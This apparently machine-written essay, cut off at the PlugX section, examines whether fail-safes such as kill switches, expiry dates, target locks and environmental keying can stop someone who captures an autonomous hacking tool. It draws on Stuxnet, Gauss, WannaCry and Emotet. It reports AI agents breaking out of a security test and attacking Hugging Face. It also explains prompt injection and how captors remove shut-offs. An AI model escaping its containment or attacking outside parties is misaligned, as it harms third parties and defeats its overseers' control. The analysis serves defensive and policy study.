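# Fail-safes in autonomous hacking tools: can they stop an adversary who captures the tool?

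## What a fail-safe in a hacking tool has to withstand

An autonomous hacking tool is software that chooses and carries out the steps of a computer intrusion without a human directing each one. The idea is older than today's AI. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have attacked by fixed rules since the 1980s. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which programs searched for flaws in software, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) note in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that those programs could handle only the file formats and kinds of flaw that the organisers had fixed in advance.

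Newer autonomous hacking tools, called agents here, have no such fixed menu. Each is built on a large language model that plans, uses other software and adapts to what it finds. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a group it assessed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

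A fail-safe is a mechanism meant to make an autonomous hacking tool harmless when an adversary gets hold of it or when it stops following commands. Proposals include kill switches, expiry dates, locks that tie a tool to one target, self-destruction, model files that resist alteration, outside limits on what an agent can reach, and keeping the valuable parts on a guarded server. Fail-safes are needed because a tool that breaks into a computer often leaves at least part of itself there, where the people with the most reason to take it apart can get at it. The operator is the party that deploys the tool. The captor is an adversary who obtains a copy, controls the machine the tool runs on, or takes over the channel that carries its commands.

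The best public measure of progress in autonomous intrusion is the cyber range, a simulated network on which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out an attack from end to end. In April 2026 AISI concluded only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. By May that model had completed a 32-step corporate intrusion in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In December AISI published results for Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted route to compromise. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve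 hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). These results need some discounting because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a router misconfiguration let the models start further inside than AISI intended. Even so, the price suggests that running costs would not be much of an obstacle for someone who captured an agent this capable.

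### The parts of an agent and where they sit

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the loop that most agents run on. The language model writes a plan and picks a tool, the agent executes the action, and the model evaluates the result before choosing the next step. Six parts make this loop possible, and what a captor can get depends on where they are located.

| Part | What it does | Self-contained agent | Remotely hosted agent |
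|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training, which hold the model's abilities | On the victim's machine | On a server of the operator or an AI company |
| Controlling software | Gives the model its task, turns its answers into actions, feeds back the results | On the victim's machine | Mostly on the server, with a small program (an implant) on the victim's machine |
| Tools | Scanners, code interpreters, and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | On the victim's machine | On the server until a step needs them |
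| Memory | Records of the goal, earlier steps, stolen passwords, maps of the network | On the victim's machine | On the server, with traces in the implant |
| Computing hardware | Runs the model | The victim's own processors | The server's processors |
| Command channel | Carries orders in and results out | Optional, and may stay silent for weeks | In constant use, with one end on the victim's machine |

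The size of large models gives operators a reason to run them remotely. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about 810 gigabytes, whereas the WannaCry worm of 2017 took up less than four megabytes. Few victims' machines could hold such a model, let alone run it unnoticed, so a self-contained agent would for now have to use a smaller and usually weaker one. Mixed designs are also possible. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small models or pieces of controlling software that make tactical decisions on the compromised machine without outside guidance, and reports that Google's threat researchers have already seen early versions of such AI-powered malware.

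A self-contained agent keeps working after someone cuts its connection, so an operator might want one inside an isolated network, but it gives every part in the table to whoever controls the victim's machine. A remotely hosted agent exposes only an implant and some traffic, but it stops if someone cuts its connection.

### Capture is a different problem from loss of control

Capture means that an adversary gains possession or control of the tool. In a loss of control, the agent itself stops following its operator, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The literature often treats the two as one problem. Just Security lists subversion by adversaries among the ways operators might lose control, alongside design flaws and unforeseen interactions between agents. The two are better kept apart when judging a fail-safe,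 because it has to withstand the captor in the first case and the agent itself in the second.

A kill switch can depend on a regular signal. For example, the agent might request permission from its operator's server every hour and shut down if it gets no reply. This can work well against an agent that has drifted from its task but hasn't altered its own controlling software, because the operator can stop replying and the agent will shut down within the hour. A captor with a copy of the program can defeat the switch by deleting the check or setting up his own server that always grants permission.

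Containment, meaning externally enforced limits on what an agent can reach, has the same weakness. A well-built barrier may hold a runaway agent, but it doesn't stop someone who steals the agent's files from running them on another computer, where the barrier doesn't exist.

Encrypting the weights on disk helps against capture, because someone who steals the disk cannot use the file. It does not stop a runaway agent, which is already running with its weights decrypted.

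The distinction between an agent that goes astray and one that an adversary captures is unclear in two cases. First, an agent that gains administrator rights on the machine where it runs can edit its own files, which puts it in roughly the same position as an adversary who has captured that machine. Second, an adversary can lead an agent astray without capturing any part of it. Language models take in text both as information and as possible instruction, as Csernatoni and Pawlak explain, so a hostile sentence in anything the agent reads, such as a document or web page, may redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection.

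### What cryptography can and cannot protect

Four ideas from cryptography recur in the designs that operators have used or proposed.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try. The weak point is almost always where the key is kept. A computer cannot run a program at practical speed while it stays fully scrambled, so the key and the unscrambled program must both be on the machine at some point. If the tool carries the key, a captor who finds it can unlock everything. Some designers therefore leave the key out and have the tool compute it from features of the intended target, which is called environmental keying.

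Hashing turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always give the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives an entirely different one, and working back from the fingerprint to the data is impractical. A program can therefore recognise a secret word without containing it, by hashing whatever it encounters and comparing the result with a stored fingerprint. How well this protects the secret depends on how hard it is to guess. A captor can find a four-digit code at once by hashing all 10,000 candidates. Hashes also reveal changes to a file, provided the captor cannot replace the stored fingerprint too.

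A public-key signature uses two linked keys. The operator keeps the private key and signs orders with it, while the tool carries the public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. A captor who reads every byte of the tool still cannot forge a valid order. He can, however, record a genuine order and send it again (a replay), unless each order contains a number that the tool accepts only once or names the copy it is meant for. He can also replace the operator's public key with his own, or delete the check. Signatures therefore prevent forgery but not removal of the check, a difference that matters in several of the later cases.

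Trusted hardware is a processor, or a sealed-off part of one, that holds keys the machine's owner cannot read. It can hash the software it has loaded and sign the hash with a key that its manufacturer installed. This process, called attestation, gives a remote party evidence that specified software is running unmodified in a specified environment. An operator could use it to release a decryption key only to an intact copy of the tool. That plan is realistic in the operator's own data centre, but on a victim's computer the operator has to use whatever hardware is there, and the victim has physical possession of it.

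### Four positions a captor can hold

A captor may have only a dormant copy of the tool, perhaps a file recovered from an infected disk. He can read whatever the operator left unencrypted, make as many copies as he likes, and alter any of them. He can also take as long as he likes to study the tool, running it in a laboratory with the clock set back and a fake network around it. Each time he restores the original copy, any counter that limits the number of runs resets. But he does not have a key derived from the target, a key held on the operator's server, or past orders that he could replay, because these were never in the file.

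A captor who controls the machine running the tool gets much more. He can read its working memory, including any key or weights the tool has unlocked. He can change the program, the clock and the network responses the tool receives. He can also copy the whole running state and record signed orders to replay later. If the agent is self-contained, this gives him nearly everything. If it is hosted remotely, he gets the implant, the traffic that passes through it, and perhaps the credentials it uses to log in to the server. Until the operator revokes those credentials, he may be able to use them to send the model his own requests.

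The third position is on the command channel, which a captor can reach by seizing a server, taking over an internet address or intercepting traffic on the network in between. He can read unencrypted messages and delay, drop or replay the rest. He can issue new orders if the tool doesn't check signatures or if the server he seized held the signing key. He doesn't automatically see the program or the weights, but many hacking tools accept updates and send back files on request, so if he can give those orders, he can use them to obtain the tool itself.

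The worst adversary for the operator is an insider with access to the source files, or an outside intruder who has reached them. This person can read the developers' original code and comments, including those for the safeguard. They can then build a version without the safeguard or add a hidden trigger of their own. They can also copy the model's weights in unencrypted form if the developers store them that way. If the signing keys are kept in the same place, they can sign new orders and have little need to replay old ones. No mechanism inside the finished tool can stop this person, so protection has to come from controls on the developers' work, such as keeping signing keys in separate hardware or requiring two people to approve a release.

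### The operator must be able to stop it, and the adversary must not

A fail-safe has to meet two conflicting demands. The operator must be able to stop the tool even when it is damaged, far away or malfunctioning, which favors a shut-off that is easy to trigger. The adversary must not be able to stop the tool, which favors a shut-off that is hidden and hard to reach. Operators also have a motive to leave the shut-off out, because they know that the victims of an intrusion would welcome one that anyone can trigger.

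Signatures let a tool reject a forged stop order, but they don't settle what it should do when it receives no messages. If the tool keeps running until a stop order arrives, an adversary can disable the fail-safe by blocking the channel. If it shuts down whenever the channel goes quiet, the same adversary can switch it off at will. Cryptography can't solve this problem, because there is no message to verify. A 2026 proposal for a hidden shut-off that only the operator's secret key can trigger addresses forgery, but the operator still has to get the order through.

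Removing a fail-safe is also worse than triggering it, because the operator loses an operation if an adversary triggers it, but an adversary who removes it and keeps the tool gains a weapon. Just Security adds that highly autonomous agents pose a particular difficulty because they are designed to defeat safeguards and rival states may be keen to sabotage them. A fail-safe may therefore have to withstand both the agent and a captor at once.

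Safeguards as different as an expiry date and a guarded server can be compared on four points: what triggers them, where they are enforced, who else could trigger or remove them, and what the captor keeps. The hourly permission check is triggered when no answer arrives. The controlling software enforces it, on the victim's machine if the agent is self-contained. Someone else could trigger it by cutting the connection or remove it by editing the program. The captor keeps all of the files.

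A captor can still gain from a tool that has shut down. Its exploits still work on any machine whose owner has not repaired the flaw, and its weights, if they were on the disk, still hold what the model learned. How much the weights are worth depends partly on what the captor could download anyway. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI declined to predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made. If they do, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year, but the captor still could not download the exploits or the operator's plans in the agent's memory from any public source.

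## Stuxnet and Gauss: limits set by date, count and target

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, targeted a control system with no internet connection. Somebody had to carry the worm in, perhaps on a USB stick, and after that nobody outside could steer it or call it off. Its operators, whom press reports identify as the United States and Israel, therefore built in the whole sabotage routine, along with several rules about when and where to stop. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011 version) describes most of these rules in detail.

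Stuxnet had a command channel. Infected machines with an internet connection contacted one of two servers, from which the operators could send new code, and copies on the same local network passed updates to one another. An antivirus company reported the worm in June 2010, and defenders later cut the operators off by redirecting the web addresses of both servers. After that, the worm's built-in rules were the only fail-safe.

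### Stuxnet's limits

Stuxnet's simplest limit was a stop date, 24 June 2012. On each new machine, its installer read the date from its configuration data, compared it with the computer's clock, and quit if the date had passed. Stuxnet made the same check before copying itself to a USB stick. An older version had a stop date of 4 July 2009, twelve days after the operators compiled its successor, so they may also have used dates to retire old copies.

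Stuxnet's cutoff date stopped it from spreading but did not remove it. Kaspersky's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* reports that the routines that infect USB sticks stopped working on 24 June 2012, and Lemos (2012) reported that week that the worm was "not dead". Stuxnet contained an uninstall routine, but the date check that Symantec describes only makes the installer exit. Copies already on disks stayed there for anyone to study. The check also relies on the local clock, so an adversary who captured the worm could get past it by setting the clock back or changing the eight bytes that hold the date.

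Before installing, Stuxnet also checked a particular Windows setting for the number 19790509 and quit if it found it. Symantec's analysts thought this was probably a "do not infect" marker. Once they had published the number, any administrator could in principle protect a machine by entering it there.

Stuxnet also deleted its files from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers. This slowed the worm but didn't limit its total spread, because every infected computer could put Stuxnet on more sticks. If each infected computer passed it to one stick, and each stick infected three new computers, the tenth round alone would infect 3^10 computers, or about 59,000. Stuxnet also spread over local networks and inside the project files of Siemens engineering software, where the three-computer limit didn't apply.

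The last rule was a description of the target. Stuxnet looked for a Windows computer running the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. It then checked whether the attached controller was a particular model, used a particular kind of network module, and was connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, made by Fararo Paya of Tehran or Vacon of Finland. If a system failed the check, the worm left the machinery alone and kept spreading. On a matching system, it monitored the motors' frequencies for about 13 days before changing them. The expected range was 807 to 1,210 hertz, and one version of the worm changed the frequency to 1,410 hertz, then to 2, then to 1,064.

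### How far it spread and what analysts recovered

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent of the computers were in Iran. The count covered only machines that could reach the command servers, so the true number was probably higher. From the samples it had collected, Symantec also traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The 12,000 infections spanned 1,800 network domains, apparently because the five organisations exchanged files with their partners.

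The target check worked much better than the date and the cap. Stuxnet escaped into 155 countries, but the only physical damage it is known to have caused was at Natanz, so the detailed description of its target did spare bystanders' machinery.

Stuxnet's limits on date, count and target did not protect the tool from anyone who captured a copy. The worm encrypted its main files on disk, but every copy carried what was needed to decrypt them, because it had to do so on each machine it infected. By 6 August 2010, seven weeks after the first report, Symantec's analysts could explain how Stuxnet hid its code inside controllers. Their dossier reconstructs the sabotage step by step, including the frequencies and waiting times.

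Each copy of Stuxnet also logged the name, domain and infection time of every computer in its chain of infection, back to the first. Analysts used these logs to identify the five organisations, and anyone who captured a single sample could use its log to see where the operators had started.

A captor could also have deleted the target check, since he could read the program that contained it. The sabotage code was written for one arrangement of converters, so he would have had little use for it without extensive rewriting. The rest of the worm was more general. It had exploits for four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not patched when the worm was in use, and drivers signed with certificates stolen from two hardware companies. These lost much of their value because Microsoft issued patches and Verisign revoked the certificates. The stop date had no effect on them. The exploits still had some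 value because many owners patch late or never, and two years later another tool was still spreading through one of the same flaws.

### Gauss hid its payload from everyone but the target

That tool was Gauss, a spying toolkit that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, disclosed in August 2012. It stole browsing histories and login credentials for banks, most of them Lebanese. Kaspersky had counted more than 2,500 infections since May, according to Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012). Its researchers found Gauss while studying Flame, a related toolkit that operators could order to remove itself.

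The researchers could read most of Gauss. The exception was a payload, protected by environmental keying, in a module that travelled on USB sticks. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* sets out the steps:

1. The module lists the folders in which Windows searches for programs (the Path). It adds the names of installed programs' folders, but only those whose first character comes after "z" in the computer's character table, such as a tilde or an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
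2. It forms every possible pair from this list.
3. It joins a fixed string, called a salt, to each pair, hashes the result, and then hashes the hash 10,000 times.
4. It compares the outcome with a value stored in the file. If no pair matches, it exits.
5. If a pair matches, the module joins a second salt to that pair, repeats the hashing, and turns the result into the decryption key.

Stuxnet and Gauss both checked whether they had reached their intended target, but removing the check from Gauss would not help someone who captured it. Gauss would still compute a decryption key from the wrong folder names and turn the payload into gibberish. The file contains neither the right key nor the folder names needed to compute it, so the captor has to find those names.

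Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success and asked the public for help. It published data from four versions of the module. Each version had its own salts, so nobody could reuse hashes computed for one version against another. Kaspersky thought the payload was large enough to hold an attack on industrial equipment like Stuxnet's.

The cryptographer Matthew Green was less impressed, arguing in *On Gauss* (2012) that 10,000 rounds of hashing are too few when anyone can rent fast graphics cards. He expected somebody to find the answer by searching all likely folder names, or by luck. In December 2012 Jens Steube, who wrote the password-recovery program hashcat, released a free tool that tested 489,000 candidates a second on one graphics card, more than 30 times the rate of an ordinary processor, according to Kaspersky's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption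 cracker* (2012).

Fourteen years later, no public report of a decryption has come to light. An intelligence agency may have succeeded in secret, since it would have little reason to announce the result. A million possible Path folders and a million possible program names give a trillion pairs, which a single card at Steube's speed could test in about 24 days. The public failure therefore suggests that either nobody with a good list searched for that long, or at least one of the names is on nobody's list, as one would expect if the target ran custom-built software.

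Roel Schouwenberg, a Kaspersky researcher, told Dark Reading that anyone could copy and paste Stuxnet's attack code, but only a few people would ever have the Gauss payload's code, even if someone broke its encryption. He also thought that breaking the encryption would not reveal the target's configuration. This seems right only for someone who finds the 128-bit key without finding the folder names, which is less practical than guessing the names. Anyone who guesses the names learns one folder and one program on the target's machine, though perhaps not whose machine it is.

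### Environmental keying and its arithmetic

Gauss is the best-known example of environmental keying in practice, but the idea is older. Riordan and Schneier (1998) described it in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* as a way to protect programs that travel across other people's computers. One of their examples is a program that searches a patent database without revealing the search to the database's owner. Another is a "directed virus" with instructions that can be decrypted only inside one company's network.

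They assume the worst about the captor, who sees everything in the program and controls everything the program sees. Their basic construction works as follows. Let N be something the tool can observe on the target, such as a machine's name, and let H be a hash function. Before release, the operator computes

K = H(N) and M = H(H(N)).

He encrypts the payload under K and puts only M, the check value, in the tool. On each machine it reaches, the tool hashes each thing it observes, hashes the result again, and compares the second hash with M. If they match, the first hash is K. A captor who reads M has no practical way to recover K from it.

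A captor can still guess N. Riordan and Schneier treat this as the main threat, and Gauss's designers added the 10,000 repetitions to slow guessing. Suppose his processor computes 10^10 hashes a second, about twice the rate Steube's tool reached on one card. At 10,000 hashes per guess, it tests a million candidates a second. The table gives the time to try every candidate; on average, he would find N in half that time.

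| Possible values of N | One hash per guess | 10,000 hashes per guess | 10,000 hashes per guess, 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.0001 seconds | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 2 minutes | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 2^60 (about a billion billion) | 3.7 years | 36,500 years | 37 years |

The table illustrates Green's complaint. Repetition multiplies the captor's work by a fixed 10,000, and he can offset most of that by renting more processors. Every extra bit of unpredictability in N doubles his work, so twenty extra bits multiply it by about a million. The choice of N therefore matters far more than the number of repetitions. The repetitions take the tool little time, though. A machine with 50 folders on the list yields 2,500 pairs, and at the speed implied by Kaspersky's figures, an ordinary processor could test them in about a sixth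 of a second.

Combining observations is a good way to make N unpredictable. Riordan and Schneier suggest hashing several machine names together, and Gauss's pairs apply the same principle. If the target's internal network has 200 named machines, the tool can quickly try all 8 million ordered triples. A captor who doesn't know the network and has to draw on a billion names from around the world faces 10^27 triples. Trying them all at 10^10 guesses per second would take about 3 billion years, even with only one hash per guess.

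This arithmetic applies only to a captor who doesn't have access to the target machine. Riordan and Schneier accept that someone with both the tool and the environment that activates it gets everything, and say that this is often not a problem. That is true for a patent search, but it is a much more serious problem for a hacking tool, because the intended victim is the person most likely to find the tool on his own machine. He can unlock the payload by running the tool there or by copying the relevant folder names to a laboratory machine. Environmental keying therefore protects the payload from Kaspersky, rival states and criminals who pick up stray copies, but gives little protection against a target who knows he has been hit.

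Riordan and Schneier also describe an expiry date that does not depend on the local clock. The operator chooses a deadline, and a server gives him a key computed from the deadline, a random number and a secret stored only on the server. He encrypts the payload with this key and stores the deadline and random number in the tool. To decrypt the payload, the tool must request the key from the server, which supplies it only before the deadline. Setting the local clock back, which defeats Stuxnet's date check, therefore does not work. But a captor who requests the key before the deadline can keep it, whoever runs the server, if dishonest, could give it to him at any time, and a tool inside an isolated plant like Natanz couldn't reach the server.

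### Why this does not carry over to a general-purpose agent

Environmental keying requires the operator to know, when he encrypts the payload, the exact values it will find on the target's machine. Gauss's operators presumably knew the folder names because someone had already been inside that machine. They could accept that the payload would never open if the target renamed a folder. Riordan and Schneier offer some tolerance through secret sharing, which splits a key so that, for instance, any five of eight observations can rebuild it. The operator still has to know all eight in advance.

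An AI agent, by contrast, is useful because it can work in a network that nobody has described to it. Its model must run everywhere the agent goes, so the key to the model must be computable in all those places. The more places there are, the less secret the key can be. The operator could derive it from something the places have in common, such as the version of Windows, but then the captor would have it too or could guess it in a second.

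An operator could still encrypt part of an agent, such as a sabotage routine, with a key derived from features of one plant, and leave the model and general tools readable. This would be worth doing for a mission like Stuxnet's, and it would hide the mission's purpose from anyone who picked up a stray copy. The captor would still have the model, which is probably the part he wants most.

### What obfuscation can hide

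A designer might hope for stronger obfuscation, a way to scramble any program so that it runs normally everywhere but nobody can work out what is inside. Malware authors often use rough versions, which slow analysts down without stopping them. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak et al., 2001) set a standard for perfect obfuscation: someone who holds the scrambled program should learn no more than they could from its inputs and outputs alone. The paper proved that no method can meet this standard for every program.

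The proof starts with a program, C, that contains two long random secrets, a and b. C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 for any other input. A second program, D, takes a program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Anyone who holds a copy of C, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1. Someone who has C only in a sealed box has no program text to feed to D and almost no chance of guessing a, so to him C looks just like a program that always outputs 0. The scrambled copy therefore reveals something that the sealed box hides. Barak and colleagues complete the proof by merging C and D into one program.

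This program is contrived. The theorem shows that no general method can obfuscate every program, but it leaves open whether a particular program can be protected, so a designer needs an argument that fits his own. Such arguments exist for a few narrow kinds of program. One is the point function, which returns yes for one secret input and no for all others, like a password check. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers can hide the secret input as long as it is hard to guess, and they can also hide a message that the program releases only when it receives that input. The locked part of Gauss has this form, with the folder names as the secret input and the payload as the message. Environmental keying is therefore one of the few cases where obfuscation is known to work.

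Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which one a scrambled copy came from. Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method for general programs in 2013, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai published one based on assumptions most cryptographers already found plausible. This was a large advance, since a general method now seems to exist for the weaker standard, but it does not overturn the 2001 result. The weaker standard only hides differences between programs that do the same thing, so a designer who wants to hide a particular secret still has to prove that this is enough. The known methods are also far too slow for ordinary software, let alone a large language model.

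Even perfect obfuscation would not stop someone who captured a general-purpose agent from pointing it at a new victim, because he wouldn't need to understand the agent to use it. Obfuscation could, however, keep him from removing a safeguard. A designer could make the agent act only on orders that carry the operator's signature, and obfuscate this check together with the rest of the program so that no one could separate the two. This would be the nearest thing to a real solution, but nobody can yet build it for a program of useful size.

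### Obfuscation and disclosure together

If the captor will be able to read and run most of what he finds, an operator can try to make the captured parts worth less. This is the approach of Bellovin, Landau and Lin in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* (2017). They divide a cyber weapon into a penetration component, which gets in, and a payload, which does the damage or steals the data. They call a weapon targetable if it meets two conditions:

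- The operator can direct it against explicitly designated targets.
- When he does, it keeps significant harm to everyone else to a minimum.

Meeting the first condition requires intelligence about the target. A network address may be out of date or shared, so the weapon should also examine the machine it reaches, ideally down to the serial numbers of its parts. The second condition is harder to meet, because other systems may depend on the target in ways the operator can't see. A foreign ministry's mail server may also serve the health ministry. Corrupting a system can harm connected systems more than destroying it would, because they may detect a dead connection but continue to use bad data. By their account, Stuxnet meets both conditions because infection elsewhere caused no significant damage.

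Their conditions concern the original attack. They treat proliferation, meaning someone else's later use of the weapon or its methods, as a separate danger that can arise in the immediate aftermath of an attack or may follow days or weeks later. To guard against the immediate kind, the operator can have the penetration component delete itself once the payload is in place, so that an investigator finds only the payload. The operator can also encrypt the payload using values taken from the target, as in Gauss.

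Hiding how a tool works only delays its reuse. Skilled people can take a captured tool apart, and others may learn from an attack that a method works even if they never see the code. To limit this delayed proliferation, Bellovin, Landau and Lin propose that the operator disclose the flaws the weapon used once it has served its purpose, so that potential victims can repair them. Encryption protects a payload built for one target, while disclosure reduces the value of exploits that would work on thousands of machines.

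Unlike most fail-safes, disclosure acts on the victims' computers and not on the tool, so a captor can't remove it by editing his copy. But the operator gives up flaws he might have used again, and people who don't install patches face more risk, since attackers study each new patch to find the flaw it repairs. Bellovin, Landau and Lin acknowledge that some older systems cannot take patches. They consider telling only friendly parties, which would preserve the flaws for use against others but leave everyone else exposed to the captor. An operator who plants a weapon in advance also probably won't know if someone has found it, so he may not realise when to disclose.

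*A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (Aitel, 2016) criticized a draft of the paper. Dave Aitel, who had built intrusion tools for a living, objected mainly that the draft's definition of a cyber weapon lumps espionage together with attack. He asked whether Gauss, which mostly stole information, was a weapon at all. He also thought that dividing a tool into penetration and payload leaves out most of what real intruders need, such as ways to keep their access, move through a network and avoid discovery.

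Aitel objected most sharply to the paper's concern about proliferation. He said the historical record showed that reuse was not a real risk, since nobody had built another Stuxnet from the original code. Nor had he seen any trouble from the publication of the source code of Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to governments. He argued that such tools are whole systems, not just pieces of code. He also thought the paper contradicted itself by worrying that others would get hold of cyber weapons while saying that using one takes great skill and detailed knowledge of the target.

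Events soon contradicted the first part of this. Within a year, criminals and states were using exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency in attacks around the world. The published version of the paper also cites Irongate, malware for industrial systems that borrowed techniques from Stuxnet and evidently came from a different group. Considering the components separately mostly resolves the contradiction, because almost anyone can use a Windows exploit, while a thief would have almost no use for a routine that sabotages 33 particular converters.

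Aitel's point about systems is better, and it explains why Stuxnet's code did not lead to a wave of copies. A thief who got the files did not get the people who planned the operation, studied the plant and tested the worm on matching equipment. An AI agent weakens this protection because it does some of that work itself. A captured agent that can survey a network and choose its own exploits gives the thief much more of the system than Stuxnet's files did.

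He also doubted that disclosure works as well as the paper assumes, because publishing a flaw often doesn't change how many machines have it, and he gave Stuxnet as an example. Gauss lends him some support, since it still relied on a Stuxnet exploit long after Microsoft issued the patch in August 2010. Disclosure is therefore not a cure, but that is little reason to withhold it, because owners who install the patch are safe from that exploit whoever holds a copy, which neither Stuxnet's stop date nor Gauss's encryption could ensure.

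## WannaCry, Emotet and PlugX: shut-offs triggered by outsiders

The makers of Stuxnet and Gauss set their tools' limits before release. A remote shut-off signal is more flexible, because the operator can decide later that a tool should stop. But other people may be able to send the signal too. Between 2017 and 2025, a security researcher and several police forces used such signals to shut down three large families of malware without help from the malware's makers.

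### WannaCry's domain check

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. It spread through EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The attack began on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study from the security company Sophos. In England, it infected at least 37 of the health service's 236 trusts, and hospitals cancelled 6,912 appointments in a week, according to an FBI affidavit published by the US Justice Department. The affidavit attributes the attack to North Korean hackers.

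Each copy of WannaCry first tried to connect to a long, meaningless web address. The worm exited if the connection succeeded, and otherwise went on to spread and encrypt files. Nobody had registered the address, so at first every attempt failed.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, registered it that afternoon without knowing what it was for. As he recounts in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year, pointing each at a sinkhole, a server that records which infected machines try to connect. Soon another analyst could not get Hutchins's sample to run, and one of Hutchins's employees wrongly concluded that the registration had caused the encryption. Hutchins settled the matter by running the worm again, and it encrypted his test machine only when he blocked its connection to the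 address.

His test also shows which infections the registration could not stop. A copy that couldn't reach the address carried on, so computers without internet access got no protection. Neither did computers on networks whose administrators had blocked the address, as they normally do with addresses that malware contacts. Hutchins credits the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with helping to prevent people from mistaking his sinkhole for the criminals' server. The registration also did nothing for files that the worm had already encrypted. Somebody also has to keep the address running. Jamie Hankins, who registered it with Hutchins, estimated that it prevented about 60 million ransomware detonations in June 2019, two years after the attack.

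The reason for the check is still uncertain. The popular explanation is that WannaCry's developers wanted a kill switch in case something went wrong, but Hutchins came to think it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even one that doesn't exist. A reply from an unregistered address would therefore suggest that the worm was in a sandbox, and the worm would exit. The malware Necurs tries five random addresses and exits if they all lead to the same place. WannaCry used one fixed address, so once that address was registered, every copy that could reach it behaved as if it were in a sandbox.

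Mackenzie also thinks this explanation is more likely, though he adds that only WannaCry's developers could confirm it. A deliberate kill switch that anyone could buy would be odd, but a badly designed one is possible because the developers were careless elsewhere. For example, they had no automatic way to match a ransom payment to the victim's decryption key.

### Versions without the check

New versions of WannaCry appeared within two days. On 14 May Matt Suiche described a variant that checked a different address, in *WannaCry* (2017). He registered that address, and about 10,000 machines in 76 countries soon connected to it. The next day the security company Check Point registered a third address, which another variant checked, as it reported in *WannaCry* (2017).

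Also on 14 May, somebody uploaded a copy with no working check to VirusTotal, a site where researchers share suspicious files. Suiche found that the exit instructions were still in this copy but the worm skipped them. Somebody had edited the finished program, so removing the shut-off hadn't required the source code. The edited copy could spread, but it couldn't encrypt anything because the archive containing the encryption program was corrupt. At the time, nobody had seen it infect a real victim.

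By late 2018 that file was the most common version of WannaCry. Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempted infections in the last three months of the year and found 12,481 different files among them. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of the detections, and every one bypassed the check. The edited copy from 14 May made up 29 percent of the detections, while the original worm appeared only 40 times.

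All 2,725 files also had a corrupt archive, which explains why nobody complained of a second wave of encryption. The files gave some protection against the original, because WannaCry skips machines it finds already infected. This outcome was luck, since someone who made the same edit but left the archive intact would have had a working version of WannaCry with no shut-off.

### Police use of Emotet's update channel

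Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers under common control, that criminals used to install other malware. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers. Emotet downloaded updates to itself on a schedule. Foreign police working with the FBI replaced the file on the servers with their own, and infected machines downloaded it at the next update, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in Vumetric's *Here's how law enforcement's Emotet malware module works* (2021). BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* cites an American affidavit stating that foreign officers, not FBI agents, replaced the file.

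The replacement file came from Germany's federal criminal police. It redirected each machine to police-controlled servers, so the criminals lost access at once. It also contained a removal routine that waited until 25 April 2021 to run. The delay may have given administrators time to collect evidence and look for other infections, according to Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices*.

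Like Stuxnet's stop date, this deadline depended on the infected computer's own clock, but that mattered much less here because the computer's owner had no reason to set the clock back. On 25 April the routine ran on roughly a million systems. It removed the setting that launched Emotet at startup and the services Emotet had installed, but left Emotet's other files and any malware it had delivered, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021).

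### PlugX's self-delete command

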